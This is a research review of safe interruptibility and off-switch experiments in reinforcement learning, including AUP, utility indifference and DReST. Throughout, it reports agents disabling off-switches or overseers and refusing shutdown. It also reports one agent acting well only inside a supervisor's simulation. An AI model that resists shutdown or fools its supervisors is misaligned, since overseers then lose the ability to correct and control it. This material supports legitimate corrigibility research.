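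Q-learners meet the condition if each agent can see what all the others did and keeps a separate entry for every combination of actions. Q-learners that record only their own actions do not meet it, and the proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. When the first agent chooses 0, it gets the reward only if the second explores, picks 0, and is not interrupted. If the second agent makes one move in ten at random, the probability of this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ = 0.9. The first agent has no record of the other's interruptions, so it learns a lower value for choosing 0.

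El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and leaving those steps out of the learning data. Deleting data this way can easily bias what remains. For example, if a path leads to a cliff edge half the time and a supervisor steps in only at the edge, deleting every interrupted attempt would make the path look perfectly safe. The method is sound in their setting because interruptions affect the choice of action, before the result is known, so whether the program deletes a step doesn't depend on how that step turned out.

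### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the agent can reach every state from every other and visits each one infinitely often. A robot that can break beyond repair doesn't satisfy the first condition, and no physical robot satisfies the second.

The guarantees also apply only in the limit of learning. Suppose Q-learning runs through the same six corridor episodes as before, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an interruption in the third, but records the interruption as WAIT. The entry for DIRECT then reaches 2.875 instead of 1.625, but the entry for BUTTON is still higher, at 3.25. The interruption no longer lowers the value of FORWARD, but it uses up an episode in which the agent would have learned that FORWARD is worth 10. If the agent keeps alternating between the routes and the supervisor keeps stopping every second DIRECT episode, DIRECT overtakes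 BUTTON after sixteen episodes, by 7.79 to 7.66, and stays ahead. A trained agent that disables its switch might therefore be a safely interruptible learner that has not trained for long enough.

In an experiment with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, Möhn ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left, from −0.06 to −0.12 with a version of Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning. The theorem doesn't apply here because the interruptions ended the episode instead of overriding an action, so the results don't count against it even though Q-learning shifted at least as much as Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from them.

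Designers sometimes want interruptions to change the learner's values. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the agent has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. If the reward function is wrong and rewards a robot for a harmful shortcut, a safely interruptible robot will keep taking the shortcut whenever nobody stops it.

Some robotics research assumes the opposite, that the reward is unknown and human interventions are the best available evidence about it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes training a policy to avoid interventions as a common approach. Typically the robot gets a reward of −1 when a person stops it and 0 otherwise, which amounts to teaching shutdown avoidance on purpose. This works well if people intervene at every mistake, but poorly if they intervene less often.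 In one example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. A method that optimised only for avoiding interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

A different difficulty is that the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume the current state contains everything relevant to the agent's choice, but many robots see only part of their surroundings and have to remember the rest. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. During an override, the memory continues to change in response to manoeuvres the network did not choose. Afterwards, it held less usable information about the task, and the drones were more likely to collide once they were back in control. The study tested three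 redesigned networks, all of which receive information about interruptions, and the best cut these collisions by 74% compared with a standard network. The study dealt with recovery from interruptions and not with incentives to avoid them, but it suggests that hiding interruptions from an agent with a memory may make it perform worse afterwards.

Scheduled interruptions remain an open problem. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its designers would want it to prepare, for instance by putting down whatever it is carrying, but an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

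They also did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. REINFORCE, for example, adds up the rewards that actually followed a choice. Recording an interrupted step as WAIT leaves those totals unchanged, so the corridor agent still tends to learn to press the button. Q-learning avoids this because it takes the value of the next state from its table.

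Langlois and Everitt later proved a more general result for methods that evaluate policies only by total reward, such as evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and keep the changes that score well. By that measure, the best policy collects the most reward while the interruptions continue. In the two-state example, that policy stays where interruptions never happen.

### Why indifference is not help

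*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly than Orseau and Armstrong do, to mean that people can halt, redirect or undo an AI agent's actions whenever they need to, and that the agent cannot interfere with the controls. A learner can be safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense and still disable its off-switch in every episode.

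For example, if the penalty for BUTTON in the corridor drops from 2 points to 0.5, Q-learning with correctly recorded overrides values BUTTON at −0.5 + 10 = 9.5 and DIRECT at 9, so the agent presses the button and disables the switch. It does so only because that route scores half a point more; its table assigns no value to avoiding interruptions. Pressing the button is also the best policy without interruptions, so the agent satisfies the definition.

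Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same weakness in an agent that plans. The agent uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to infer what a person values. It has a 10% chance of starting with a faulty reward function, and it receives as much reward for shutting down as it would expect for carrying on. It lets people switch it off if avoiding its shutdown button would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids the button if doing so brings a small gain, perhaps because it can put the button's parts to another use. In Carey's example, that small gain turns the expected outcome for the human from positive to negative, whatever instructions the human gives.

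Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved a general version of this result in *Corrigibility* (2015), for agents whose reward is balanced in this way, an approach called utility indifference. Such an agent will not give up any reward, however small, to make sure that it can still be shut down later. In their example, an agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent will not make the machines obey a shutdown command if doing so takes any extra effort.

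In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) classify interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference. They note that indifferent agents may have no reason to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, or to make sure they receive the right instructions. The comparison is reasonable in terms of incentives, but a table-based learner has no plans for its equipment and can only learn to repeat whichever actions earned more reward.

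Soares and colleagues use the word "corrigible" for a more cooperative kind of agent, one that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and repairs a broken shutdown button or at least reports it. It also ensures that any agents it builds can be shut down. MIRI described safe interruptibility as an attempt to formalise part of this idea. If the corridor's switch broke and the agent could repair it for a penalty of 1 point, Q-learning would give the repair a lower value than carrying on, because a working switch doesn't raise any value in the table.

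Carey and Everitt propose a stricter standard for shutdown. The agent must shut down whenever a person asks, and it must make sure the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. Shutting it down must also do no harm on balance. Under the second requirement, an agent can fail by withholding information, even if it never interferes with the off switch. Safe interruptibility doesn't address this, because it concerns only what the agent learns from interruptions people have already decided to make.

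## Which agents disabled the off-switch in experiments?

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa describe what happens after unlimited training. Three studies between 2017 and 2021 trained agents for a limited time in small grids with an off-switch. Every agent could have collected more of the task's reward by disabling the switch, but some left it working.

### Two neural networks in a warehouse

Leike and colleagues present their off-switch grid as a warehouse. The agent's route leads through a narrow corridor, where people often need to stop it before it collides with a worker. Langlois and Everitt later adapted this layout, which has a cell that stops the agent half the time and a button on a longer route. A stopped agent keeps losing 1 point per step until the episode ends.

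Pressing the button gains far more than the detour costs. Suppose the direct route takes n steps and going via the button takes d more. Without discounting, an agent that gets through on the direct route collects 50 − n. An interrupted agent loses a point on each of the 100 steps and never reaches the goal, so it ends on −100. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the direct route has an expected return of

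½ (50 − n) + ½ (−100) = −25 − n/2

An agent that presses the button always reaches the goal and collects 50 − n − d. Pressing it therefore raises the expected return by

(50 − n − d) − (−25 − n/2) = 75 − n/2 − d

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the direct route as 8 steps and the button route as 12. With n = 8 and d = 4, the expected return is −29 on the direct route and 38 via the button, so an agent that leaves the button alone gives up 67 points. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the difference to about 46, mainly because a stuck agent incurs many of its losses late in the episode.

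Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents in the grid, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, with the help of a learned value function. Rainbow is an off-policy method that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table. Both agents used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each agent trained for a million steps from each of 20 random seeds. Leike and colleagues discarded each agent's five worst runs because A2C is prone to entropy collapse, in which a policy stops varying its actions and so stops exploring.

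A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. Leike and colleagues note that this makes a difference of only 4 points in their plots. That figure matches their performance function, a safety score hidden from the agent, which counts reward only in episodes without an interruption. By that measure, the direct route scores 42 and the button route scores 38, because pressing the button takes four extra steps. The difference can look marginal because the score leaves out every episode in which Rainbow was stopped in the corridor and lost 100 points.

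Rainbow had plenty of opportunity to find the button, since its moves were entirely random at first and the share of random moves fell to 1% over 900,000 steps. The A2C result is a little harder to interpret, because a run that never found the button would have had a low return and would likely have been removed with the worst quarter of runs. The result is best read as what A2C learns when its training goes well.

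Rainbow's result also depended on which action the program used to update its values. When an interruption held the agent in the corridor, the network might propose "left" while the agent carried out "up", which kept it in the same cell. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated its value for "up". Updating the value for "left" would have treated the interruption as part of the environment and given Rainbow a reason to press the button.

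### Why being on-policy is not the explanation

A2C is on-policy and Rainbow is off-policy, so the results seem to fit the rule that on-policy agents disable the switch and off-policy agents leave it alone. But the two agents also differ in many other ways, including how they explore and what their networks store. Langlois and Everitt tested the rule with much simpler agents, most of which differed only in how they valued the next state.

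They first extended the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, and rules that determine the next state and the reward. A modified-action Markov decision process adds an action selection function,

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary task, this is just the probability that the policy assigns to a. In the interruption cell, the function follows the policy half the time and forces a fixed move the other half. The same function can describe a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond, or errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit on smaller hardware.

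Langlois and Everitt distinguish an agent's virtual policy, which it submits, from its empirical policy, which is the behaviour that results. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that judges each policy only by its total reward. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version, updates on the next action the agent carries out. Virtual Sarsa updates on a next action drawn from the virtual policy, much like Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa.

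In the off-switch grid, Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. All four of their objectives would lead to the same best policy if the agent always carried out its chosen actions.

Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch and Virtual Sarsa did not, although both are on-policy and used the same kind of table, grid, learning rate and 10% share of random moves. They differed only in which next action they used for the update, so being on-policy does not explain why agents disabled the switch. The behavior depends on whether the action selection function affects the values that the algorithm is trying to learn. It affects them in Empirical Sarsa, but it does not appear in the equations for Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa.

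Langlois and Everitt classified each trained agent by whether it was more likely to head towards the button or away from it at the first fork in its route. They report that all the final policies for a given algorithm fell into the same class. The paper gives the number of runs as both 10 and 15, and their length as both 10 million and 100 million steps.

The experimental evidence for Virtual Sarsa is less clear than for the other three algorithms. The convergence proofs require a learning rate that shrinks over time, but in this grid a shrinking rate made the agents extremely slow to learn how much reward they lose from a permanent interruption. Langlois and Everitt therefore fixed the rate at 0.1, so the learned values never quite settled. Individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between the two routes, and the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of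 training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this, which is plausible, but the proofs remain stronger evidence for this algorithm than the experiment.

### Two ways around an override

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that an agent can have if it takes account of overrides. An adversarial state incentive leads the agent to seek situations where overrides restrict it less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off-switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, it changes its own choices so that the override does not happen. They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions.

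Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive. Its values account for overrides at later steps, but it chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out. The state incentive is enough to make it go to the button, because the interruption cell is several steps ahead when it chooses. The evolution strategy has both incentives. In another task, it learned to behave as intended in a supervisor's simulation and exploit a flaw in the reward outside it.

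The way Empirical Sarsa chooses actions can also leave it with no stable policy to converge to. In one example, the supervisor overrides an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. While the policy is less than certain to choose it, the action is worth at least 2.8, compared with 2 for the best alternative, so the agent should choose it more often. Once the agent is certain to choose it, the override begins and the action's value drops to −0.8. Every policy therefore produces action values that make a different policy better.

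These results don't fully explain A2C, a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simpler method of this type, in a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The action selection function favoured whichever actions the policy gave a low probability. The evolution strategy adapted by choosing the worst action 65% of the time, so the agent carried out the best one more often and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54.

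REINFORCE therefore doesn't simply find the policy with the highest total reward when something modifies its actions. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. Their theorems don't predict A2C's result either, but it is still easy to understand because the returns A2C learns from include the losses in the corridor.

### Why the same agents drank the whisky

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the two algorithms that left the off-switch alone, also failed to avoid damage to themselves. In the whisky task, an agent can earn 5 extra points by drinking whisky on the way to a piece of gold worth 50, but most of its later moves are then random. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four cells by two. Purely random moves do less harm in such a small space, so they biased the random moves away from the gold. Both algorithms drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and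 the evolution strategy went around it.

The explanation is the same as for the off-switch. Q-learning values each cell beyond the flask on the assumption that the agent will make its best move from there. Its estimate for drinking therefore includes the 5 points but no deduction for the loss of control. Empirical Sarsa learns from the moves the agent carries out after drinking, most of which are random, so its estimate for the whisky falls.

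Leike and colleagues had seen the same contrast in neural networks. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its Q-learning update but learned to avoid it when they switched to a Sarsa update. They had also turned off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. When they used three real rewards in each update, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the consequences of its random moves then entered its estimates directly.

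Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the program recorded the move that the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it, because the loss of control would then count as part of the environment. But recording interruptions in this way would also teach Q-learning to disable the off-switch. To get both tasks right, the designer has to decide in advance which interference the agent should ignore and which it should learn from. The learner can't work this out for itself, because a supervisor's override and a malfunction look the same in its data. In both cases, the agent chose one action and carried out another.

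This solution is limited because a designer can treat a modification as an environment event only if the modification depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. That excludes interventions by a supervisor who examines the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

The whisky results make it hard to treat leaving the off-switch alone as a sign that an agent accepts supervision. Q-learning ignored the supervisor the same way it ignored the loss of control over its own movements. Avoiding the whisky also did not require a self-model, since Empirical Sarsa learned to do so with a table of numbers after drinking it many times.

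### When shutdown is part of the task

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested agents in Correction, a grid where the episode ends unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red when shutdown occurs. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns 1 point for reaching the goal. Shutdown is an environment event from the start and nobody replaces the agent's actions, so there is no override for Q-learning to ignore.

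An ordinary Q-learner disabled the switch when shutdown was part of the task but left it alone when the interruption was an override. Q-learning is off-policy in all of these grids, so this difference is further evidence against explaining the behavior by on-policy learning.

The result is weak evidence of anything more specific, because the grid gives the agent little choice. An agent disables the switch just by touching it, and it cannot reach the goal while the switch is on. It earns nothing unless it disables the switch, so any competent reward-maximiser will do so. In the warehouse, by contrast, an agent could leave its switch working and still reach the goal half the time.

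Turner and colleagues designed the grid to test a remedy, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns action values for each of them as well as for its main task. Write Qᵢ for the values under auxiliary function i, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

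penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary functions do not have to describe anything that people care about. Turner and colleagues generated 30 of them at random and set λ to 0.67.

The method relies on very different goals often depending on the same things. For example, breaking a factory machine interferes with every goal that requires the machine, so the penalty can discourage the agent from breaking it even if the designers forgot to mention it. Shutdown is an extreme case, since an agent that is off can achieve almost nothing. Disabling the switch therefore changes how much the agent can achieve under nearly every auxiliary function.

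### Which versions of the penalty worked

To keep the agent from disabling the off-switch, the penalty has to count increases in the agent's attainable values as well as decreases. A variant called Decrease AUP penalised only decreases, and its agent disabled the switch, because staying on doesn't reduce any of those values. An earlier method called relative reachability failed for the same reason. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, which avoiding shutdown doesn't do.

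The model-free version of AUP penalised both increases and decreases in attainable utility and still disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their default discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch on the first step is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing on that step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second step. After scaling, this difference of 1 becomes a penalty of 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003 points, while the goal is worth 1. The agent can avoid almost the whole penalty by acting one step before the deadline.

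Comparing the present with the starting state doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can still disable the switch at the start, so its attainable values already include what it could achieve by staying on. This variant and the model-free one left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The penalty for ending the episode at the goal then exceeds the reward for getting there, so the agent has no reason to complete its task.

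Two versions of AUP, the standard version and Inaction AUP, left the switch alone at the normal setting. Both use a model to compare the result of acting now and then doing nothing with the result of doing nothing throughout. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch carries a large penalty. The standard version makes this comparison from the agent's current situation at each step, while Inaction AUP compares the agent's situation with the one that would have resulted if it had never acted. In another grid, this led Inaction AUP to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

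The agents that passed the Correction test were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The model-free version, the closest to the other learners discussed here, failed. Passing is a modest achievement, because the best possible outcome is for the agent to leave the switch on and never reach the goal, so an agent that never moved would also pass. However, the standard version completed its task in the other grids, so it was not simply inactive.

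### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains the closest recent counterpart to the A2C result. It describes a version of the off-switch grid with two shutdown tiles. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time and has a button that disables the tile. At one of the tiles, the agent can also refuse shutdown without penalty as part of its choice of action. The experiment used an actor-critic method, the family that includes A2C, with 64 random seeds.

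With both tiles active, the trained agents reached the goal in 87.5% of runs and accepted shutdown in about 6%. At the tile where they could refuse shutdown, they refused in 78% of runs and pressed the tile's button in only 11%. They couldn't refuse at the other tile, where an agent gets through only 10% of the time unless it has pressed that tile's button. They must have pressed that button in most runs to reach the goal as often as they did.

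A separate group of agents could not refuse shutdown at either tile. They pressed the button for the tile where refusal had been possible in 62.5% of runs, and in 79.7% when the other tile was already off. The results fit the account that avoidance comes from comparing returns, because agents mostly ignored a button when they had another way to stay on that lost less reward, and used it much more often when they didn't.

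Before learning by trial and error, these agents trained on 512 episodes that followed the best routes, some of which went via the buttons, so they did not have to discover the buttons themselves. In these demonstrations, the agent also refused every shutdown it could. The experiment therefore supports the finding that actor-critic methods keep using a button that increases reward, but it provides weaker evidence than the A2C result does that they will discover such a button.

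In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) varied how an overseer's intervention affects a simulated learner. The learner earns reward from its own task and a fixed 3 points for bringing clean water to a person who asks for it. The overseer intervenes when the learner proposes a harmful action, and the learner can switch the overseer off. When an intervention ended the run and the learner's own task was worth 6 points a step, all five trained learners frequently switched the overseer off. When the overseer only corrected the action, the probability of switching it off rounded to zero.

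Balogh notes that the corrected learner had no need to switch the overseer off because the overseer was doing the work for it. Corrections reduced the learner's reward too little to make disabling the overseer worthwhile. This is a simpler explanation than the difference between an environment event and an override. Balogh also calculated the updates from a complete model of the task instead of from experience, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about what a model-free learner would discover.

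Researchers have also tested language models in the original grid, but without repeating the learning experiment. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the grid and an instruction to reach the target efficiently. The model took the 12-step route via the button even when its prompt was fixed, so that it could not learn from earlier episodes. It switched to the 8-step route after receiving warnings whenever it stepped on the button. Results for Gemini 3 Flash were mixed.

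Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on a text version of the off-switch task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden performance function, close to the 42 points for an uninterrupted direct route, so it looks like a safely interruptible agent. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked straight into the cell and, when it was shut down, concluded that it had picked the item up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on the off-switch task.

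The table compares the agents that learned or planned in these experiments.

| Study | Algorithm | Treatment of the interruption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | A2C | Override | Disabled the switch |
| Leike and colleagues | Rainbow, with a Q-learning update | Override, with the executed action recorded | Left it alone |
| Langlois and Everitt | Q-learning | Override | Left it alone |
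| Langlois and Everitt | Virtual Sarsa | Override | Left it alone, with some instability |
| Langlois and Everitt | Empirical Sarsa | Override | Disabled the switch |
| Langlois and Everitt | Evolution strategy | Override | Disabled the switch |
| Turner and colleagues | Q-learning | Environment event | Disabled the switch |
| Turner and colleagues | Model-free AUP | Environment event | Disabled the switch |
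| Turner and colleagues | Planners: Starting state AUP, Decrease AUP, relative reachability | Environment event | Disabled the switch |
| Turner and colleagues | Planners: standard AUP, Inaction AUP | Environment event | Left it alone |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Actor-critic, unable to refuse shutdown | Environment event | Pressed the button in 62.5% or 79.7% of runs |
| Balogh | Policy gradient with a known model | Environment event that ended the learner's run | Often disabled the overseer |
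| Balogh | Policy gradient with a known model | Override that corrected the action | Almost never disabled the overseer |

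## Which changes to training stop the avoidance, and what do they cost?

In most of these experiments, agents disabled an off-switch because interruptions lowered their return. If that is the whole explanation, changing how interruptions affect the return should stop the avoidance without any other change to the agent. Safe Sarsa does this by changing one term in the update, and attainable utility preservation does it with a penalty. The remedies below also change only rewards or training data. None adds, removes or edits a self-model, so each tests whether the avoidance comes from the return. A successful remedy doesn't prove that a large network has no self-model, but it shows that the avoidance depended on something other than a self-model.

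### Treating an interruption as a cut

When the supervisor switches off the corridor agent, the program assigns a value of 0 to everything that would have followed, as if the agent had finished its task.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same mistake in ordinary training. Programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent starts again somewhere new, and then treat the stop as the end of the task. Their correction, called partial-episode bootstrapping, makes the fresh estimate depend on why the episode stopped:

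- if the task itself ended: r
- if something else cut the episode short: r + γ · V(s′)

V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the return available from the state where the cut happened. In Q-learning, this is the highest value in that state's row.

In the third corridor episode, the supervisor steps in while the agent is in the live corridor, where going forward has a value of 5. The fresh estimate becomes

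0 + 1 × 5 = 5

so the entry stays at 5 instead of dropping to 2.5. Interruptions no longer move it, and uninterrupted episodes raise it towards 10. DIRECT then approaches 9 while BUTTON approaches 8, so the agent learns to leave the switch working. The program still records that the agent went forward, so this remedy works without treating the interruption as an override.

Pardo and colleagues tested the method on time limits, not off-switches. In one grid, an agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or a goal worth 20. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent headed for the nearest goal, even from cells where it couldn't arrive in time. With the correction, the agent always headed for the goal worth 50. They also used PPO to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

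The PPO result is encouraging because the guarantees for Q-learning don't cover policy-gradient methods. However, the method needs a learned value function, which plain REINFORCE doesn't have.

Pardo and colleagues note that their correction is valid for any cause of early termination, provided the agent's estimates are reliable. For an off-switch, as with overrides, this means some runs through the live corridor have to go uninterrupted, or the agent never learns the value of going forward. The correction can also hide a danger from the agent if people always step in to prevent it.

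When a time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input instead. A hopping robot trained this way learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the resulting fall no longer affected its return.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. If destruction would leave the AI worse off, it has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the outcome. The usual method is a compensatory reward that replaces whatever the interruption took away.

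In the corridor, an interruption takes away 10 points. If the program pays the agent x points for each interruption, DIRECT is worth

−1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × x = 4 + x/2

A compensating reward of 10 for being switched off raises this return to 9, the same as if there were no interruptions. If the reward is below 8, BUTTON still gives a higher return. If it is above 10, the agent gets more reward for being switched off than for finishing, so it would learn to cause interruptions if it could. Riedl and Harrison mention this difficulty when they discuss compensation, and add that the reward must also be applied to the right states.

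Partial-episode bootstrapping can be understood as a way to calculate the compensating reward for an interruption. Adding V(s′) to the update has the same effect as giving the agent a reward of V(s′) and ending the episode, and this reward adjusts automatically as the agent's estimates improve. Unlike bootstrapping, an explicit compensating reward also works with REINFORCE. With it, an interrupted DIRECT episode would return 9 instead of −1, which is more than the 8 from BUTTON.

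Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalise the idea to an agent whose reward function changes from R to R′ partway through its work. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a one-off correction:

correction = (best expected return under R) − (expected return under R′)

When the reward function changes from R to R′, an agent maximising its corrected reward provably follows the best policy for R before the change and the best policy for R′ after it. We can treat shutdown as the case where R′ is always zero, so the correction equals the entire lost return.

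Their example is a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to people wearing them. Without a correction, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks, which earns it 0.99 points per person on average. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough would earn about 0.50. The robot manipulates an event that determines its later reward, much as the corridor agent does when it presses the button. The correction cancels what the robot would gain from the extra drinks, so the robot goes back to judging people's ages.

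These results assume that the agent knows how its world works and can calculate expected returns accurately. The correction is also fragile, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less for the return under R′, which would make the correction more stable. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal, including utility indifference, had yet met all their requirements for a corrigible agent.

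### Letting the agent carry on in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison's red button removes the need to calculate a compensating reward. When a person presses it, the program disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of its surroundings. The person can then drive the robot away by remote control while the agent keeps earning reward in the copy, so the interruption doesn't lower any of the agent's value estimates.

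Reconnecting the agent is harder. If it regained control immediately, it would be away from the rewarding cell and lose points on the way back, which could teach it to disable the button. The program therefore runs two copies of the agent. One walks the robot back using a frozen table, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has received, the program transfers the updated table to the robot and ends the simulation.

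With this method, the agent never disabled the button and scored 9,967, the same as an agent that nobody interrupted. But the robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or walking back. The score includes reward from the simulation, so it overstates how much of the real task the robot completed.

The gradual handover was important. Without it, the agent scored 9,758 and still left the button alone, probably because it hadn't discovered that disabling the button would raise its score to 9,945. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and changed the reward for other cells from −1 to 0, the agent without the handover disabled the button every time, while the agent with the handover did not.

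Building the simulation is easy for a small grid but much harder for a real robot. The agent can learn to avoid interruptions if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, and to seek them if it is easier. Riedl and Harrison assume that the agent can't inspect or change the code that connects it to the simulation. They don't prove that their method always works, even for a simple Q-learner.

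### Discounting repeated episode lengths

Bootstrapping, compensation and simulation all replace the return that an interruption takes away. Thornley and colleagues instead try to stop agents from favouring one episode length over another, using a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and it earns less in a run if it has often chosen the same run length earlier in the series. Every run looks identical to the agent and it has no memory of previous runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

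In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so each repetition reduces the reward. The highest total coin value the agent could collect in an episode of the chosen length is m. Dividing by m makes the best short episode and the best long episode worth the same.

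Cullen and colleagues give an example grid small enough to work through. The episode lasts two steps, or three if the agent presses a shutdown-delay button by entering its cell. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short episode and a coin worth 4 in the long one, so under an ordinary reward it should always press the button.

Now suppose the agent plays the grid twice under DReST with λ = 0.9, ignoring the usual discounting of later rewards. In the first run, the best coin earns 1 whichever length the agent chooses, since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1. In the second run, the best coin earns

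- 0.9^(1 − ½) = 0.949 if the agent repeats its first length
- 0.9^(0 − ½) = 1.054 if it chooses the other length

An agent that always presses the button earns 1.949 in total, while one that presses it with probability one half earns 2.001 on average. An agent that remembered its first choice could earn 2.054 by switching, so the training has to prevent it from remembering. The penalty grows over a longer series. By the 32nd run, an agent that had chosen the same length every time would earn only 0.195 for the best coin.

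### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

Thornley and colleagues use two measures to evaluate the result. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the coin value the agent collects, on average, as a fraction of the most it could have collected in an episode of the length it chose.

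In the small grid, four agents that always take the best coin for their chosen length would score as follows.

| Probability of pressing the button | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All four have perfect usefulness, although the first collects twice as much as the last. An agent that presses the button half the time, and misses the larger coin in half of those cases, would have a usefulness of 0.75.

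### What the gridworld agents learned

Thornley and colleagues trained ten table-based REINFORCE agents with DReST and ten with ordinary rewards. The agents with ordinary rewards learned to press the shutdown-delay button almost every time. The DReST agents, each trained on 2,048 series of 64 runs, learned to press it about half the time. They then took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they had not.

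Average neutrality was 0.995 for the DReST agents and 0.199 for the others. An agent that pressed the button about 97% of the time would score 0.199. The DReST agents were slightly less useful, at 0.900 compared with 0.936, and took about as long to learn as the others.

Designers may not know m, the best possible total for each length, so Thornley and colleagues tried training without dividing by it. They used a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anywhere from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so the agents chose their less common length at least 11% of the time even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

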